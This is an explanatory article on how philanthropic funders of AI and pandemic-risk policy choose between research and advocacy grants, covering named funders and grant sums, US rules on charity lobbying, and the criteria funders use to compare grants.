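# How philanthropic funders choose between research and advocacy in catastrophic-risk policy

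## What do research and advocacy grants pay for, and who makes them?

Catastrophic-risk policy covers the laws, standards and government programmes that aim to prevent global disasters. Philanthropists in this field focus mostly on advanced artificial intelligence (AI) and on pandemics, natural or engineered. Governments and AI companies do their own work on both, but independent work depends largely on a small number of foundations and donor funds. Each must decide how much to spend on finding out which policies would help and how much on getting policies adopted.

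A research grant pays for finding out how a risk works or which policies would reduce it, including drafting the policy options. An advocacy grant pays for getting a policy adopted, kept or stopped, by briefing officials, building coalitions, campaigning in public or lobbying. In US tax law, lobbying means communicating with legislators or the public to support or oppose specific legislation, so a group can advocate for safer AI without lobbying in this sense.

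### The range of fundable work

A donor might want a law requiring AI developers to let outside experts test a powerful model before release, or might want to know whether such a law is a good idea. Either way, the donor can fund work ranging from advocacy aimed at legislators to research further removed from lawmaking. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* covers most of that range. It lists the grants that the fund's evaluators recommended in 2025 to Jaan Tallinn, the Skype co-founder who pays for them.

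Academic research is the furthest removed from the vote on a law. Researchers might study what a test can detect and how often it would miss a dangerous ability. The fund recommended $311,000 for one academic group, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative at the University of Oxford. Think tanks are a step closer because they draft policy options that specify which models a law covers, which agency checks them, and what happens to a company that refuses. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy ($572,000) does this kind of drafting, as does the Technology and Security Policy Center at RAND, a much older research organisation ($1.02 million).

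Some grants pay for people rather than documents. The Horizon Institute for Public Service recruits and trains specialists in AI and biotechnology, then places them on fellowships in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Such a grant adds to what an office knows when it considers a bill, but doesn't buy a position on it. Briefing is closer to advocacy, because an outside expert tells officials what the evidence implies for a decision they have to make. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London briefs the British government on both AI and biological risks ($565,000).

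Encode, which began as a student group, does coalition work, joining with other civil-society organisations to back or oppose AI bills ($516,000). Public campaigns try to change what voters think, or at least what politicians believe voters think. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, gathered signatures for an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The institute now also pays online creators to make material about AI risk, according to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a running digest of funders from Manifund, a platform for public grant proposals.

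A lobbyist asks legislators to support or oppose a particular bill. The Center for AI Safety lobbies through a sister organisation, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. The action fund co-sponsored SB 1047, a 2024 California bill on the duties of AI developers, which the governor vetoed. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $772,000 for the action fund and $289,000 for the centre. Election spending influences which legislators will vote on a bill. Public First Action, led by two former members of Congress from opposite parties, supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. US charities may not spend on candidates at all.

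Some grants relevant to policy pay for neither research nor advocacy. The same list shows $1.5 million for SecureDNA, which offers free software that companies selling synthetic DNA can use to check orders for dangerous sequences. Legislators can more easily require screening when a working tool exists.

### Why the line blurs

The ordering by distance is useful, but no point along it cleanly separates research from advocacy. Many think tanks publish a study one month and brief a committee on it the next, with the same staff. Donor funds also support both. In its first nine months, Longview Philanthropy's Frontier AI Fund supported 18 organisations in research, engineering, field-building, communications and advocacy.

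Teles and Schmitt (2011), in the *Stanford Social Innovation Review*, treat research as one of the things that advocates buy. Their main case is the US health care reform of 2010. Advocates of reform spent hundreds of millions of dollars over many years, and Teles and Schmitt include university and think-tank research in that spending, alongside media campaigns, coalition-building and grassroots organising. Policy staff had worked out the outline of the reform well before the presidential candidates took it up. Teles and Schmitt also attribute part of the eventual success to academic work at Dartmouth College that showed how costs could fall while services improved. On this view, a study can be an early part of a campaign even if the scholar who wrote it had no campaign in mind.

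Research can also go unused. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) recalls that in the early and mid-2010s, many academics already thought zoning restrictions raised US housing costs, but almost no organisers were pressing policymakers about it. Small early grants to pro-housing groups made Coefficient the largest funder of that movement. The case suggests that research and advocacy grants can complement each other, at least where scholars largely agree on the answer. It is weaker evidence about AI, where scholars often disagree.

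The most practical way to label a grant as research or advocacy may be to ask whether the grantee could reach the opposite conclusion and still fulfill the grant's purpose. A university group funded to study pre-release testing could find it useless and still have done its job, but a coalition funded to campaign for testing could not.

### The terms of a grant

Funders also choose how much to restrict the use of a grant. A general support grant can be spent on anything within the recipient's mission. According to Manifund, Coefficient Giving made a three-year general support grant of $25.6 million in 2025 to BlueDot Impact, an organisation that trains people for work on AI safety. A project grant pays for one defined piece of work. In 2026 Schmidt Sciences, the research foundation of the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, joined other funders in a call for studies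 of how multiple AI systems behave together, with awards of up to $1 million over one to two years. Some grants fall between these two types, such as the one to RAND that the Survival and Flourishing Fund describes as general support of a single centre. The centre can spend the money on any of its work, but the rest of RAND can't use it.

General support lets a group change its plans as events change, but it also makes it hard to see what a donor's money paid for. The AI Policy Institute, which polls Americans about AI and argues for regulation, can spend its recommended $1.64 million on surveys, meetings with officials or rent. Nearly every entry on the Survival and Flourishing Fund's list is general support of some kind, so readers can't reliably divide the list into research and advocacy from the entries alone.

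Most policy grants rest on a theory of change, the chain of steps by which the grant is supposed to reduce a risk. A grant for a staff placement, for example, might pay an AI specialist's salary in a committee office. The specialist spots a gap in a draft bill, the committee closes it, the bill passes, and a developer then finds a dangerous ability during the tests that the law requires. If each of these five steps had a 70 per cent chance of success given the ones before it, the whole chain would succeed about 17 per cent of the time. Research usually starts further from the end of the chain, so more steps have to succeed, but one good result can contribute to several chains. Coefficient Giving wrote in its 2025 letter that it has no single theory of change for AI and spreads its grants across different approaches.

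A grant's counterfactual impact is what would not have happened without it. Suppose a think tank needs $1 million, and there is an 80 per cent chance that another donor would pay if the first one declined. In expectation, the first donor adds only $200,000 to the think tank's budget. The rest frees the other donor's money for something else, which may be better or worse. In *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF*, Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, says it investigates the "counterfactual likelihood of funding" on behalf of contributors to its pooled fund.

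The best-known example in AI safety is a $250,000 grant that Coefficient Giving made in 2019 to a student side project that became MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. MATS began with five fellows and no permanent full-time staff. It now runs several cohorts a year, each of around 100 people, and reports that over 80 per cent of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. Few donors were interested in AI safety in 2019, so the grant plausibly made a large difference. The programme's later success is not proof of this, because we don't know what the students would have done if Coefficient Giving had turned them down.

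### The funders

Manifund supplies most of the figures in the table, as of 1 November 2026. It warns that many are best guesses and that some money is counted twice when one funder gives through another. Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* covers the group's own fund. The figure for the pledge by the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, comes from Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026). The figure for the older foundations comes from *Humanity AI 500M foundation coalition launches*, on the commercial site Granted AI, and deserves more caution.

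| Funder | Latest sum | What it funds | Where the money comes from | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million in 2025 from its AI fund and its general catastrophic-risk fund; about $1 billion expected in 2026 | AI safety research, AI policy, training; biosecurity through a separate fund | Mainly Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, through Good Ventures | Manifund |
| OpenAI Foundation | At least $1 billion pledged for the year from March 2026, across all programmes | Health research, AI resilience, community groups | A 26 per cent stake in OpenAI | Observer |
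| Longview Philanthropy | Over $75 million in 2025, across all causes | AI safety and policy, nuclear weapons policy | Wealthy donors whom it advises | Manifund |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $63.13 million recommended in its 2026 main round | Mostly AI risk, from technical research to campaigning | Jaan Tallinn and, since 2026, Dustin Moskovitz | Manifund |
| Future of Life Institute | $7.08 million in grants in 2025 | AI risk management, scientific societies, media | Largely a 2021 cryptocurrency gift from Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of Ethereum | Manifund for the sum |
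| Founders Pledge | Over $1 million to AI projects in the first half of 2026 | Risks of frontier AI, among other catastrophic risks | Entrepreneurs and other donors | Founders Pledge for the sum |
| Older foundations (Ford, MacArthur, Packard and others) | $500 million pledged jointly; not a yearly figure | AI and democracy, among other social questions | Endowments and founders' fortunes | Granted AI |

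Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is the largest of these funders. It investigates and recommends grants, while Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, holds the money, about $10 billion, according to Observer. Forbes India's *Change agents* puts Moskovitz's remaining personal fortune at another $11 billion and notes that the couple's AI giving works through research, policy advocacy "and even lobbying".

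Coefficient Giving's media page listed over $8 billion in giving since 2014, across more than 6,000 grants, as of mid-November 2026. A job advertisement from that summer, *Multiple roles, U.S. AI Policy and Public Policy*, lists over $5 billion for the same period. The media page's figure is the better one to use, because the advertisement probably repeated an old number. A few months of giving at recent rates could hardly account for the difference.

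Much of that money is unrelated to catastrophic risk. Coefficient directed over $1 billion in 2025, and more than $400 million of its grants that year aimed to improve the lives of people and farm animals, according to Coefficient Giving's *Cool Things Our Global Health & Wellbeing Grantees Accomplished in 2025* (2026). Some of the AI money also went to technical safety research, which studies how to make AI systems behave safely, rather than to policy. Technical safety received $157 million in 2025, up from $46 million the year before. Using the table as a measure of policy spending would therefore overstate that spending several times over.

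The 2026 figure is an uncertain forecast. In March, Coefficient's chief executive warned in the annual letter that AI giving might not rise dramatically that year, because creating new organisations takes staff time that could go to larger grants for existing ones. By May, Coefficient expected to direct about $1 billion in AI grants from Good Ventures alone. Manifund found only about $287 million of 2026 grants in the two funds' public lists, but those lists omit some very large grants, such as a commitment of up to $160 million to Resolution, a new non-profit that studies how to align AI systems with human interests.

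There are also fewer independent donors than rows in the table. Moskovitz funded $29.03 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 round, nearly half of it. An organisation that Coefficient has turned down may therefore be able to get money from the same donor through the fund, where different people make the decisions. The fund's focus is also narrower than its name suggests. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*, a reader's classification of grantees based on their websites, assigned 86 per cent of the 2025 money to AI and 7 per cent to biosecurity.

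Longview's growth is hard to measure. Its hiring materials, since removed, gave a target of $200 million for 2026. The August edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* noted that a running total on Longview's website had risen from $89 million at the end of 2025 to $266 million by June. That increase of $177 million would put Longview near its 2026 target in half a year. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that further growth across the field depends partly on AI companies listing on the stock market.

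The OpenAI Foundation has paid out much less than it has pledged. Its stake in OpenAI was worth around $130 billion when it pledged $1 billion in grants, yet in 2024 it gave away $7.6 million, according to WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026). By late September 2026 it had paid out nearly $200 million. The grants it has described in detail are mostly outside catastrophic-risk policy. *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) announced more than $125 million for scientific datasets, and *Supporting Communities* (OpenAI Foundation, 2026) lists 163 local non-profits that share $50 million in unrestricted grants. The programme closest to catastrophic risk, AI resilience, covers biological and cyber threats and the safety of AI models. In June the foundation said it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for this programme, but by 1 November it had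 not published the recipients.

The older American foundations worked on other issues before they turned to AI. Ten of them, including Ford, MacArthur, Mellon and Omidyar, formed the Humanity AI coalition, whose pooled fund was due to begin making grants in 2026. Granted AI reports that MacArthur has already given $2 million each to the AI Now Institute and to an AI programme at the Brookings Institution. Both do policy research, but neither focuses mainly on catastrophic risk. The William and Flora Hewlett Foundation is not among the ten, but its connection to the choice between research and advocacy predates the AI boom. The longer version of Teles and Schmitt's article appeared on its website.

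## What does the law let a foundation fund?

US tax law divides charities into public charities and private foundations. Both fall under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code, so donors can deduct gifts to either from their taxable income. Most policy groups are public charities, which have broad financial support and may lobby within limits. A private foundation, such as Good Ventures, gets its money from one donor or a few and owes a penalty tax on any money it spends on lobbying.

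Under these rules, a foundation can fund as much research as it likes and a good deal of advocacy. It can also support groups that lobby, as long as it doesn't earmark its money for lobbying.

### What counts as lobbying

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency, answered a charity's inquiry about what counts as lobbying. According to its letter (IRS, 2004), a foundation engages in direct lobbying when it gives its view of specific legislation to legislators, their staff or officials who are helping to write the bill. Grassroots lobbying means giving the public a view of specific legislation and calling on people to act on it. The letter is general information and not a binding ruling, but it follows the Treasury's regulations closely.

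Much advocacy falls outside both definitions. Contacting executive agencies about their regulations isn't lobbying, because the term covers only attempts to influence a legislative body. US controls on the export of AI chips, for example, come largely from rules that the Commerce Department writes. A foundation could pay a group to press the department for tighter rules, but not to press Congress for a bill that would require them. A public campaign about the dangers of engineered viruses also isn't lobbying if it takes no position on a bill.

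Research can argue for a position without counting as lobbying if it presents the facts fully and fairly enough for readers to reach their own conclusion. The Treasury regulation *Propaganda influencing legislation* (Code of Federal Regulations, 2012) exempts such work as "nonpartisan analysis, study, or research", but the foundation can't distribute it only to people on one side of the issue.

In one of the regulation's examples, a study concludes that a pesticide is extremely harmful, supports a Senate bill to ban it and names the undecided senators on the committee. The study is still exempt because it also sets out the pesticide's advantages and contains no call to action. If it included a call for readers to write to those senators, it would count as lobbying. A study of pre-release testing for AI models could endorse a testing bill on the same terms.

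Whether a report counts as lobbying can depend as much on how a group distributes it as on its content. In one example, an organisation spends $5,000 on a report for a lobbying campaign, then mails it to 10,000 people with a letter asking them to contact legislators. The costs of the report, the letter and the mailing all count as lobbying. If the organisation also sends the report to universities and newspapers, on a normal scale and without the letter, the research costs no longer count. A foundation that only funded a charity's report has more protection, because later lobbying use affects it only if lobbying was the main purpose of its grant, or if it knew or should have known that the charity was preparing the report mainly for lobbying.

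Foundations may also advise legislators if a committee or another governmental body asks in writing. A letter from one senator doesn't qualify. The foundation must make its answer available to every member of the committee. The answer can include opinions on the bill if the committee asked for them or if they relate directly to the material requested.

### Grants to groups that lobby

The simplest way for a foundation to support a group that lobbies is a general support grant. If the group is a public charity, the foundation owes no tax on the grant unless it earmarks the money for lobbying, which means the two agree, orally or in writing, that the money will go to lobbying. In an example from the IRS's *General support grants to public charities*, a charity tells a foundation that it lobbies its state legislature on mental health law, and the foundation gives it general support. The foundation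 owes no tax even if the charity later spends the grant on that lobbying.

Project grants follow a different rule, because the foundation knows more about where its money will go. According to the IRS's *Specific project grants*, a foundation may support a project that includes lobbying if it earmarks none of the grant for lobbying and gives no more than the project's non-lobbying budget. If a think tank plans a $500,000 project on AI testing, with $450,000 for research and briefings and $50,000 for lobbying, a foundation can give up to $450,000.

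If the foundation gave the full $500,000, the extra $50,000 would be a taxable expenditure. At the IRS's published rates, the foundation would owe a 20 per cent tax, or $10,000, and another $50,000 if it failed to correct the expenditure in time. A manager who knowingly and wilfully agreed to the payment without reasonable cause could personally owe 5 per cent, or $2,500. A manager who refused to correct it could owe up to $20,000 more.

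The ceiling applies to each foundation separately. Two foundations could give $250,000 each and cover the whole think-tank budget, including the lobbying, without either owing tax. In its letter, the IRS confirms that a foundation doesn't need to consider where the rest of the money comes from, even if the charity is approaching only other foundations. The rule therefore only stops a foundation from being the sole funder of a project that includes lobbying.

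A foundation may rely on the charity's own budget unless it has reason to doubt it. In one of the regulation's examples, a foundation promises $40,000 a year to a project with an annual budget of $100,000, half of which the charity plans to spend on lobbying. The charity instead spends $90,000 on lobbying in the first year. The foundation owes no tax for that year because it had no reason to doubt the budget. If it learns of the overspending but still pays the second instalment, and the charity again spends $90,000 on lobbying, $30,000 of that instalment is taxable.

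Some foundations go further than the law requires and forbid grantees to lobby with their money. *The Project Grant Rule* (2023), a guide from the advocacy advisers Alliance for Justice, calls it a popular misconception that project grants need such a ban. *Lobbying overview for private foundations*, by the law firm Adler & Colvin, notes that a grant agreement can instead state that the funds are not earmarked for lobbying. A ban forces a grantee to find other money for any lobbying, while the milder wording leaves it free to choose whether to use the grant.

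### How much a public charity may lobby

A charity that receives general support from a foundation must still stay within its own limits on lobbying. By default, lobbying may not be a "substantial part" of a charity's activities, and the law doesn't define "substantial". *Present Law and Background Relating to the Federal Tax Treatment* (2022), by the staff of Congress's Joint Committee on Taxation, describes how courts have disagreed. One court found lobbying substantial at roughly 16 to 20 per cent of spending, another found less than 5 per cent of activities insubstantial, and a third rejected percentages as the test.

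Charities other than churches can avoid this uncertainty by filing a one-page form to choose a fixed scale under section 501(h). The scale depends on what the charity spends each year on its exempt purposes, as the IRS's *Measuring lobbying activity* sets out:

| Yearly spending | Share allowed for lobbying | Most that this band can add |
|---|---|---|
| First $500,000 | 20 per cent | $100,000 |
| Next $500,000 | 15 per cent | $75,000 |
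| Next $500,000 | 10 per cent | $50,000 |
| Above $1.5 million | 5 per cent | $775,000 |

A charity's total lobbying allowance can't exceed $1 million, which it reaches at $17 million of spending. Grassroots lobbying can use at most a quarter of that allowance. Political Law Briefing (2026), a law firm's white paper, gives the same bands and grassroots limit, so the figures are current.

A charity that spends $3 million a year may therefore spend $300,000 on lobbying. The first three bands allow $100,000, $75,000 and $50,000, and 5 per cent of the remaining $1.5 million adds another $75,000. Up to $75,000 of the $300,000 may go to grassroots lobbying. If the charity exceeds a limit, it owes a tax of 25 per cent on the excess. It loses its tax exemption only if its lobbying normally exceeds 150 per cent of the limit, which the IRS generally judges over four years.

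The scale favours small organisations. The $3 million charity can devote 10 per cent of its spending to lobbying, while one that spends $50 million can devote only 2 per cent. Congress set the cap in 1976 and has never adjusted it for inflation, although prices have risen more than fivefold since then. Five independent charities spending $3 million each could spend a total of $1.5 million on lobbying, compared with $900,000 for a single charity spending $15 million. A donor who wants more lobbying therefore has a legal reason to support several groups. The groups must be independent, because the law treats affiliated charities as one when setting the limit.

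Public charity status generally requires broad public support or some other qualifying basis, such as being a university. A new policy group that gets nearly all its money from one foundation may therefore fail to qualify, and the IRS would then treat the group itself as a private foundation. This is a practical risk in a field where one couple supplies so much of the money.

### When donors want more

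Donors who want to exceed these limits have to use other legal forms, and they usually give up the charitable deduction.

| Who spends the money | Lobbying | Election spending | Charitable deduction for the donor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private foundation | Penalty tax, apart from the exceptions above | May not support candidates | Yes |
| Public charity | Within limits | May not support candidates | Yes |
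| 501(c)(4) organisation | No limit | Yes, if not its main activity | No |
| Limited liability company | No charity limit | Yes, under election law | Only when the company gives to charity |
| Individual | No limit | Yes, under election law | No |
| Political committee | Not its main purpose | Its main purpose | No |

A 501(c)(4) organisation, such as Public First Action, is a non-profit that promotes social welfare. Lobbying can be its only activity, and it can support candidates as long as that isn't its main activity. An action fund is usually a 501(c)(4) organisation that works beside a charity, as the Center for AI Safety Action Fund does with the Center for AI Safety.

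A private foundation can't get around its own lobbying limits by giving to a 501(c)(4) organisation. The grant agreement must expressly forbid lobbying with the money, and the foundation has to monitor how the recipient spends it. Public charities that make grants, however, may earmark money for lobbying by other charities if they count it against their own limits, as the IRS letter and Alliance for Justice's *Public foundations can lobby* both explain. Whether a pooled fund can pay for lobbying therefore depends partly on whether it is legally a public charity.

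Some donors work through a limited liability company, an ordinary business form that can make grants, invest and pay for political work. Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan chose this form for the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative in 2015. Others give to politics in their own names. Moskovitz and Tuna pledged $20 million in 2016 to groups opposing Donald Trump's election. Donors can also fund political committees, which exist to influence elections. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz backs one such committee, Leading the Future, which supports candidates who favour lighter AI regulation. Political committees generally have to disclose their donors, while 501(c)(4) organisations generally do not.

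Donors pay more to fund lobbying because they lose the deduction. Suppose a deduction saves a donor 35 cents for each dollar given. A $1 million gift to a 501(c)(4) organisation costs the donor the full $1 million, but a gift of about $1.54 million to a charity would cost the same after tax. The lobbying would have to do at least 1.54 times as much good per dollar to be worth choosing. The difference is smaller for donors who already give more than they can deduct, as some billionaires do.

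Money already in a foundation is less flexible. The foundation rules apply to the money in Good Ventures but not to the money Moskovitz still holds personally.

### Britain and China

The Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales, allows a charity to campaign for a change in the law if this supports its charitable purpose. There is no fixed percentage or spending cap, but political activity can't become the charity's sole and continuing activity, and a charity may never support a party or candidate. Britain also has no separate class of private foundation with its own lobbying tax, so a British foundation could pay directly for a campaign on an AI bill, for which an American foundation would owe a penalty tax. Separate election laws limit some campaign spending before a vote.

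China restricts the organisations themselves far more. Independent groups often need a government body to sponsor them before they can register as non-profits. Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, operates as a social enterprise rather than a charity. Since 2017, foreign non-profits have had to register with the police or work temporarily through an approved Chinese partner, and the law forbids them to fund political activities. A foreign foundation interested in Chinese AI policy is therefore largely limited to research, academic exchanges and technical meetings. The law alone could explain why outside donors fund research in China instead of public campaigns.

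### Does US law explain the preference for research?

The American rules make research easier to fund. A foundation can choose a research question, pay the whole cost and specify the work in detail, but it owes tax if it chooses a bill and pays lobbyists to pass it. Foundations that want to avoid legal advice and budget checks may reasonably find research simpler, even where advocacy would be lawful.

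Most charities, however, lobby far less than the law allows. Fewer than 3 per cent of public charities reported any lobbying on their 2023 tax forms, according to *Nonprofit lobbying* (Sato 2026), from the charity-data organisation Candid. In 2018, 3,448 charities on the 501(h) scale reported spending a total of $229 million on lobbying, an average of about $66,000 each, according to the Joint Committee. The scale allows that much for a charity that spends only about $330,000 a year. Large charities are more likely to lobby, so many of these groups were probably well below their limits, but the totals can't show this directly because they don't match each charity's lobbying with its budget.

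Ignorance of the law may explain part of the gap. In a 2022 survey of about 2,300 charity directors, only 32 per cent knew that their organisation could support or oppose legislation, according to *Nonprofits may engage in advocacy and limited lobbying but few do so* in The Conversation. The survey also found that 25 per cent of charities had lobbied at some point, compared with 74 per cent in a similar survey in 2000.

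That decline is probably exaggerated. Sato notes that the two surveys sampled charities differently and that one deliberately included extra charities that lobbied. Sato and the researchers also disagree on the share of charities that knew the rules in 2000, giving 54 per cent and 73 per cent respectively. The longer *PENS Advocacy Report* (2023) from Independent Sector, the coalition that commissioned the 2022 survey, describes the share of charities that lobby as stable over three decades.

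We can also infer little from these figures about groups that specialize in AI or pandemic policy. Among surveyed charities that did no advocacy or lobbying, 56 per cent said policy work wasn't applicable to their mission. That reason would hardly apply to a think tank that drafts AI legislation, which is also more likely to have a lawyer who knows the rules.

The law therefore does little to explain why foundations would generally prefer research to advocacy. A foundation can fund briefings, coalitions, public education and work on agency rules without running into the lobbying limits, and grantees can use its general support for some lobbying too. Legal limits matter most for election spending and for large campaigns to pass a particular bill, which may have to rely on a donor's personal money instead.

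## By what criteria do funders compare a research grant with an advocacy grant?

Funders who want each dollar to do the most good usually choose causes before grants. Within a cause, they judge research and advocacy by the same criteria. Funders who start from concerns about people's rights or the power of technology companies use different criteria and often reach other conclusions.

### Choosing a cause

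Coefficient Giving's *Strategic Cause Selection* (2025) describes a widely used three-part test. Importance is how many people a problem affects and how badly. Neglectedness is how little money and attention others give it. Tractability is whether more money could lead to real progress. Cancer, for example, kills about eight times as many people as tuberculosis but receives roughly 100 times as much research funding. That is about 12 times as much per death, so tuberculosis is the more neglected disease.

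Over the past decade, Coefficient has come to give more weight to importance and somewhat less to tractability, which it found hard to judge a few years ahead. Zoning reform had repeatedly failed when Coefficient began funding pro-housing groups, but California and New York City have since passed major reforms. This change in weighting probably helps advocacy more than research, because a strict tractability test would rule out a campaign whenever legislators showed no interest in it, even though their interest can change within a year.

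Funders also consider how neglected each approach within a cause is. If many donors fund AI policy research and few fund advocacy, advocacy looks better on this criterion. But donors may neglect an approach because it doesn't work. *tlevin's quick takes*, a series of forum comments, argues that people overuse neglectedness and should look directly at importance and tractability at current margins. On this view, a small advocacy budget is a reason to investigate advocacy, but the funder still has to ask what the next $1 million would achieve.

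A funder's choice of cause excludes some grants before anyone compares them. When Coefficient Giving invited proposals on AI governance, it considered only work likely to have major relevance to global catastrophic risks. A study of bias in hiring software would normally fail that test, however good it was.

### Comparing grants within a cause

A funder next looks at the theory of change and asks what the field lacks. *Questions We Ask Ourselves Before Making a Grant* (Levine 2019), adapted from Coefficient's internal guidance for its grantmakers, lists several things a field might need, including sound analysis of what policies should be, "insider" advocacy to legislators and business leaders, and "grassroots" advocacy that builds public support. If a well-drafted AI testing bill exists but no legislator has heard of it, a briefing will probably do more than another study. Research is more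 useful when legislators want a bill but nobody has worked out what it should require.

Caleb Watney, who took over Coefficient Giving's US AI policy work in 2026, wants both research and advocacy. In *Introducing Our New Managing Director of Public Policy, Caleb Watney* (Coefficient Giving, 2026), he describes philanthropy's role as ensuring there are "well-vetted ideas on the shelf and thoughtful people in the room".

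Levine warns against elaborate theories of change in which several grantees must work together in highly specific ways. He thinks funders can usually judge each grant separately, unless they are effectively the only funder in a field. That exception matters in AI policy because Coefficient provides so much of the money. If it pays for the drafting of a policy and nobody else pays for briefings, the draft may go unread.

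Funders next consider the people who would do the work. Levine writes that many of Coefficient's favourite grants support someone who is already excellent at what the field needs and let that person decide how to spend the money. Outsiders can read a researcher's papers, but much of an advocate's record consists of private meetings and relationships. To judge an advocate, a funder may therefore have to rely more on what officials and other advocates say.

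An organisation suited to research may not be suited to advocacy. When a research group asks for money to campaign on its findings, Coefficient considers whether an advocacy group could run the campaign better.

To judge counterfactual impact, a funder needs to know what would happen without its grant. Levine is wary when a well-funded organisation offers a project the funder will find especially attractive, because the organisation might do the project anyway and the grant would then really pay for something else. He suggests asking why the organisation can't use money it already has. The Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds research, asks applicants how likely it is that very similar work would happen soon without its support. Advocacy complicates this further, because a law might have passed even if the group had never existed.

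Room for more funding is the amount of extra money a group could use well. Levine reports that grantees often ask for less than they should because they have never seriously considered a larger budget. Coefficient sometimes asks them what they would do with twice as much. Through such conversations, a proposal for flu vaccine research at the University of Washington grew into a larger grant that also covered computer-aided protein design. The legal cap on lobbying can also limit room for more funding, because a charity that has reached the cap can't spend a larger grant on more lobbying.

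### The funding bar and hits-based giving

A grant can do well on all these criteria and still be a worse use of money than something else. Funders therefore set a funding bar, the minimum expected benefit per dollar they will accept. To set its bar for health and economic grants, Coefficient Giving measures benefit in units equal to the value of giving $1 to someone who earns $50,000 a year (*Cost-Effectiveness*, 2025). The same dollar is worth 100 units to someone who earns $500, and a year of healthy life is worth about 100,000 units.

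The bar is around 2,000 units per dollar, or a year of healthy life for every $50. Coefficient raises it when it finds more excellent opportunities than it can fund and lowers it when it has more money to give.

A grant can meet a funder's bar with a very low chance of success if success would be valuable enough. Coefficient Giving's *Hits-Based Giving* (2025) compares a $1 million grant that would certainly prevent 500 deaths with one that has a 10 per cent chance of preventing 5,000. Both prevent 500 deaths in expectation, so Coefficient sees them as equally promising. Under hits-based giving, a funder accepts that most grants may achieve little because a few may achieve a great deal. Coefficient, then called Open Philanthropy, said in its original 2016 essay on the idea that it was open to work that was more than 90 per cent likely to fail.

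Luke Muehlhauser, who runs Coefficient's AI governance team, opened Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* (2020) with a philanthropic success in nuclear policy. As the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, the Carnegie and MacArthur foundations funded a task force on the security of its nuclear weapons. Carnegie's president arranged for Ash Carter and his co-authors to present their report to Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar. Carter then stayed to draft what became the Nunn-Lugar Act with the senators' staff. By 2013, the resulting programme had dismantled or eliminated more than 7,600 warheads.

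Nunn later said the report had an "astounding effect" on him and other senators. But he, Lugar and their staff were already working on a similar plan, so some version of the law might have passed without the report. The case also doesn't favour research over advocacy, because the report had its effect through a briefing and a drafting session.

Famous successes are a poor guide to how often such grants succeed, because the failures are harder to find. Coefficient Giving lists some of its own failures, including its support for pandemic preparedness advocacy after COVID-19, when Congress never authorised most of the proposed funding. Coefficient also suspects that its models and intuitions are more often too optimistic than too pessimistic, and considers this a practical reason to prefer lower-risk grants.

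### Rough cost-effectiveness estimates

Coefficient's staff often make a back-of-the-envelope calculation to see whether a grant clears the bar. Open Philanthropy's *How we use back-of-the-envelope calculations in our grantmaking* (2025) works through several real grants under invented names. One paid for researchers to test the accuracy of a handheld scanner that detects lead in paint, so that regulators in poorer countries could use it to find and remove leaded paint.

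| Step in the estimate | Figure |
|---|---|
| Yearly harm from lead in poorer countries | About 2.3 trillion units |
| Share of that harm from paint | 5 per cent |
| Share of the problem in countries that would adopt the scanner | 20 per cent |
| Reduction in lead exposure from paint in those countries | 32 per cent |
| Chance that the research validates the scanner | 50 per cent |
| Credit due to development of the method | 10 per cent |
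| Years by which the grant speeds it up | 8 |
| Coefficient's share of the credit for development | 80 per cent |
| Expected benefit | About 2.3 billion units |
| Cost | About $350,000 |

The expected benefit is the product of the rows above it. Dividing that by the cost gives about 6,500 units per dollar, well above the bar. The staff tried a pessimistic value for each input in turn, and the result stayed above 2,000. It could fall lower if two inputs were wrong together. For example, it would be about 1,600 if only half as many countries adopted the scanner and its development deserved only half as much credit.

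In the credit row, Coefficient gives development of the method only 10 per cent of the credit for the benefits of scanning. The rest goes to others, including the regulators who use the scanner and the advocates who push for its adoption. So the estimate for a research grant already includes a guess about how much advocacy contributes.

In another example, an advocacy group that campaigns for better treatment of farmed chickens spent $1 million over two years and contributed to corporate commitments covering about 34 million animals at any one time. Coefficient gave the group 80 per cent of the credit for national victories and 10 per cent for global ones. After allowing for the work still needed to make companies keep their promises, Coefficient credited the group with 5.4 million animals.

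This estimate uses results the group had already achieved, whereas the lead estimate relied on a prediction for each step. The effects of advocacy can therefore be easier to estimate than those of research when a group has won many similar campaigns. Laws on catastrophic risks provide less of this evidence because each passes at most once, and many groups may have pushed for it.

Even estimates for health grants change a good deal. More than a year after funding a trial of a tuberculosis treatment, Coefficient's staff thought they should have put the trial's chance of success at 30 per cent instead of 40. They also thought the grant would speed up the drug's adoption by three years instead of one.

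Estimates are much harder to make for catastrophic risks, because researchers can't count the deaths from an AI catastrophe that hasn't happened the way they can count deaths from tuberculosis. *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions*, a forum review of ways to set a funding bar, rates randomised trials as impossible and natural experiments as unlikely. It recommends estimating intermediate outputs and using sanity checks.

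The probabilities also rest on weaker evidence. Open Philanthropy's *Technical and philosophical questions might affect our grantmaking* (2017) contrasts 50 per cent confidence that a fair coin will land on heads with 10 per cent confidence that "transformative AI" would arrive within 20 years. The term means AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The coin estimate has a known basis, while the AI estimate combines many kinds of evidence with intuition.

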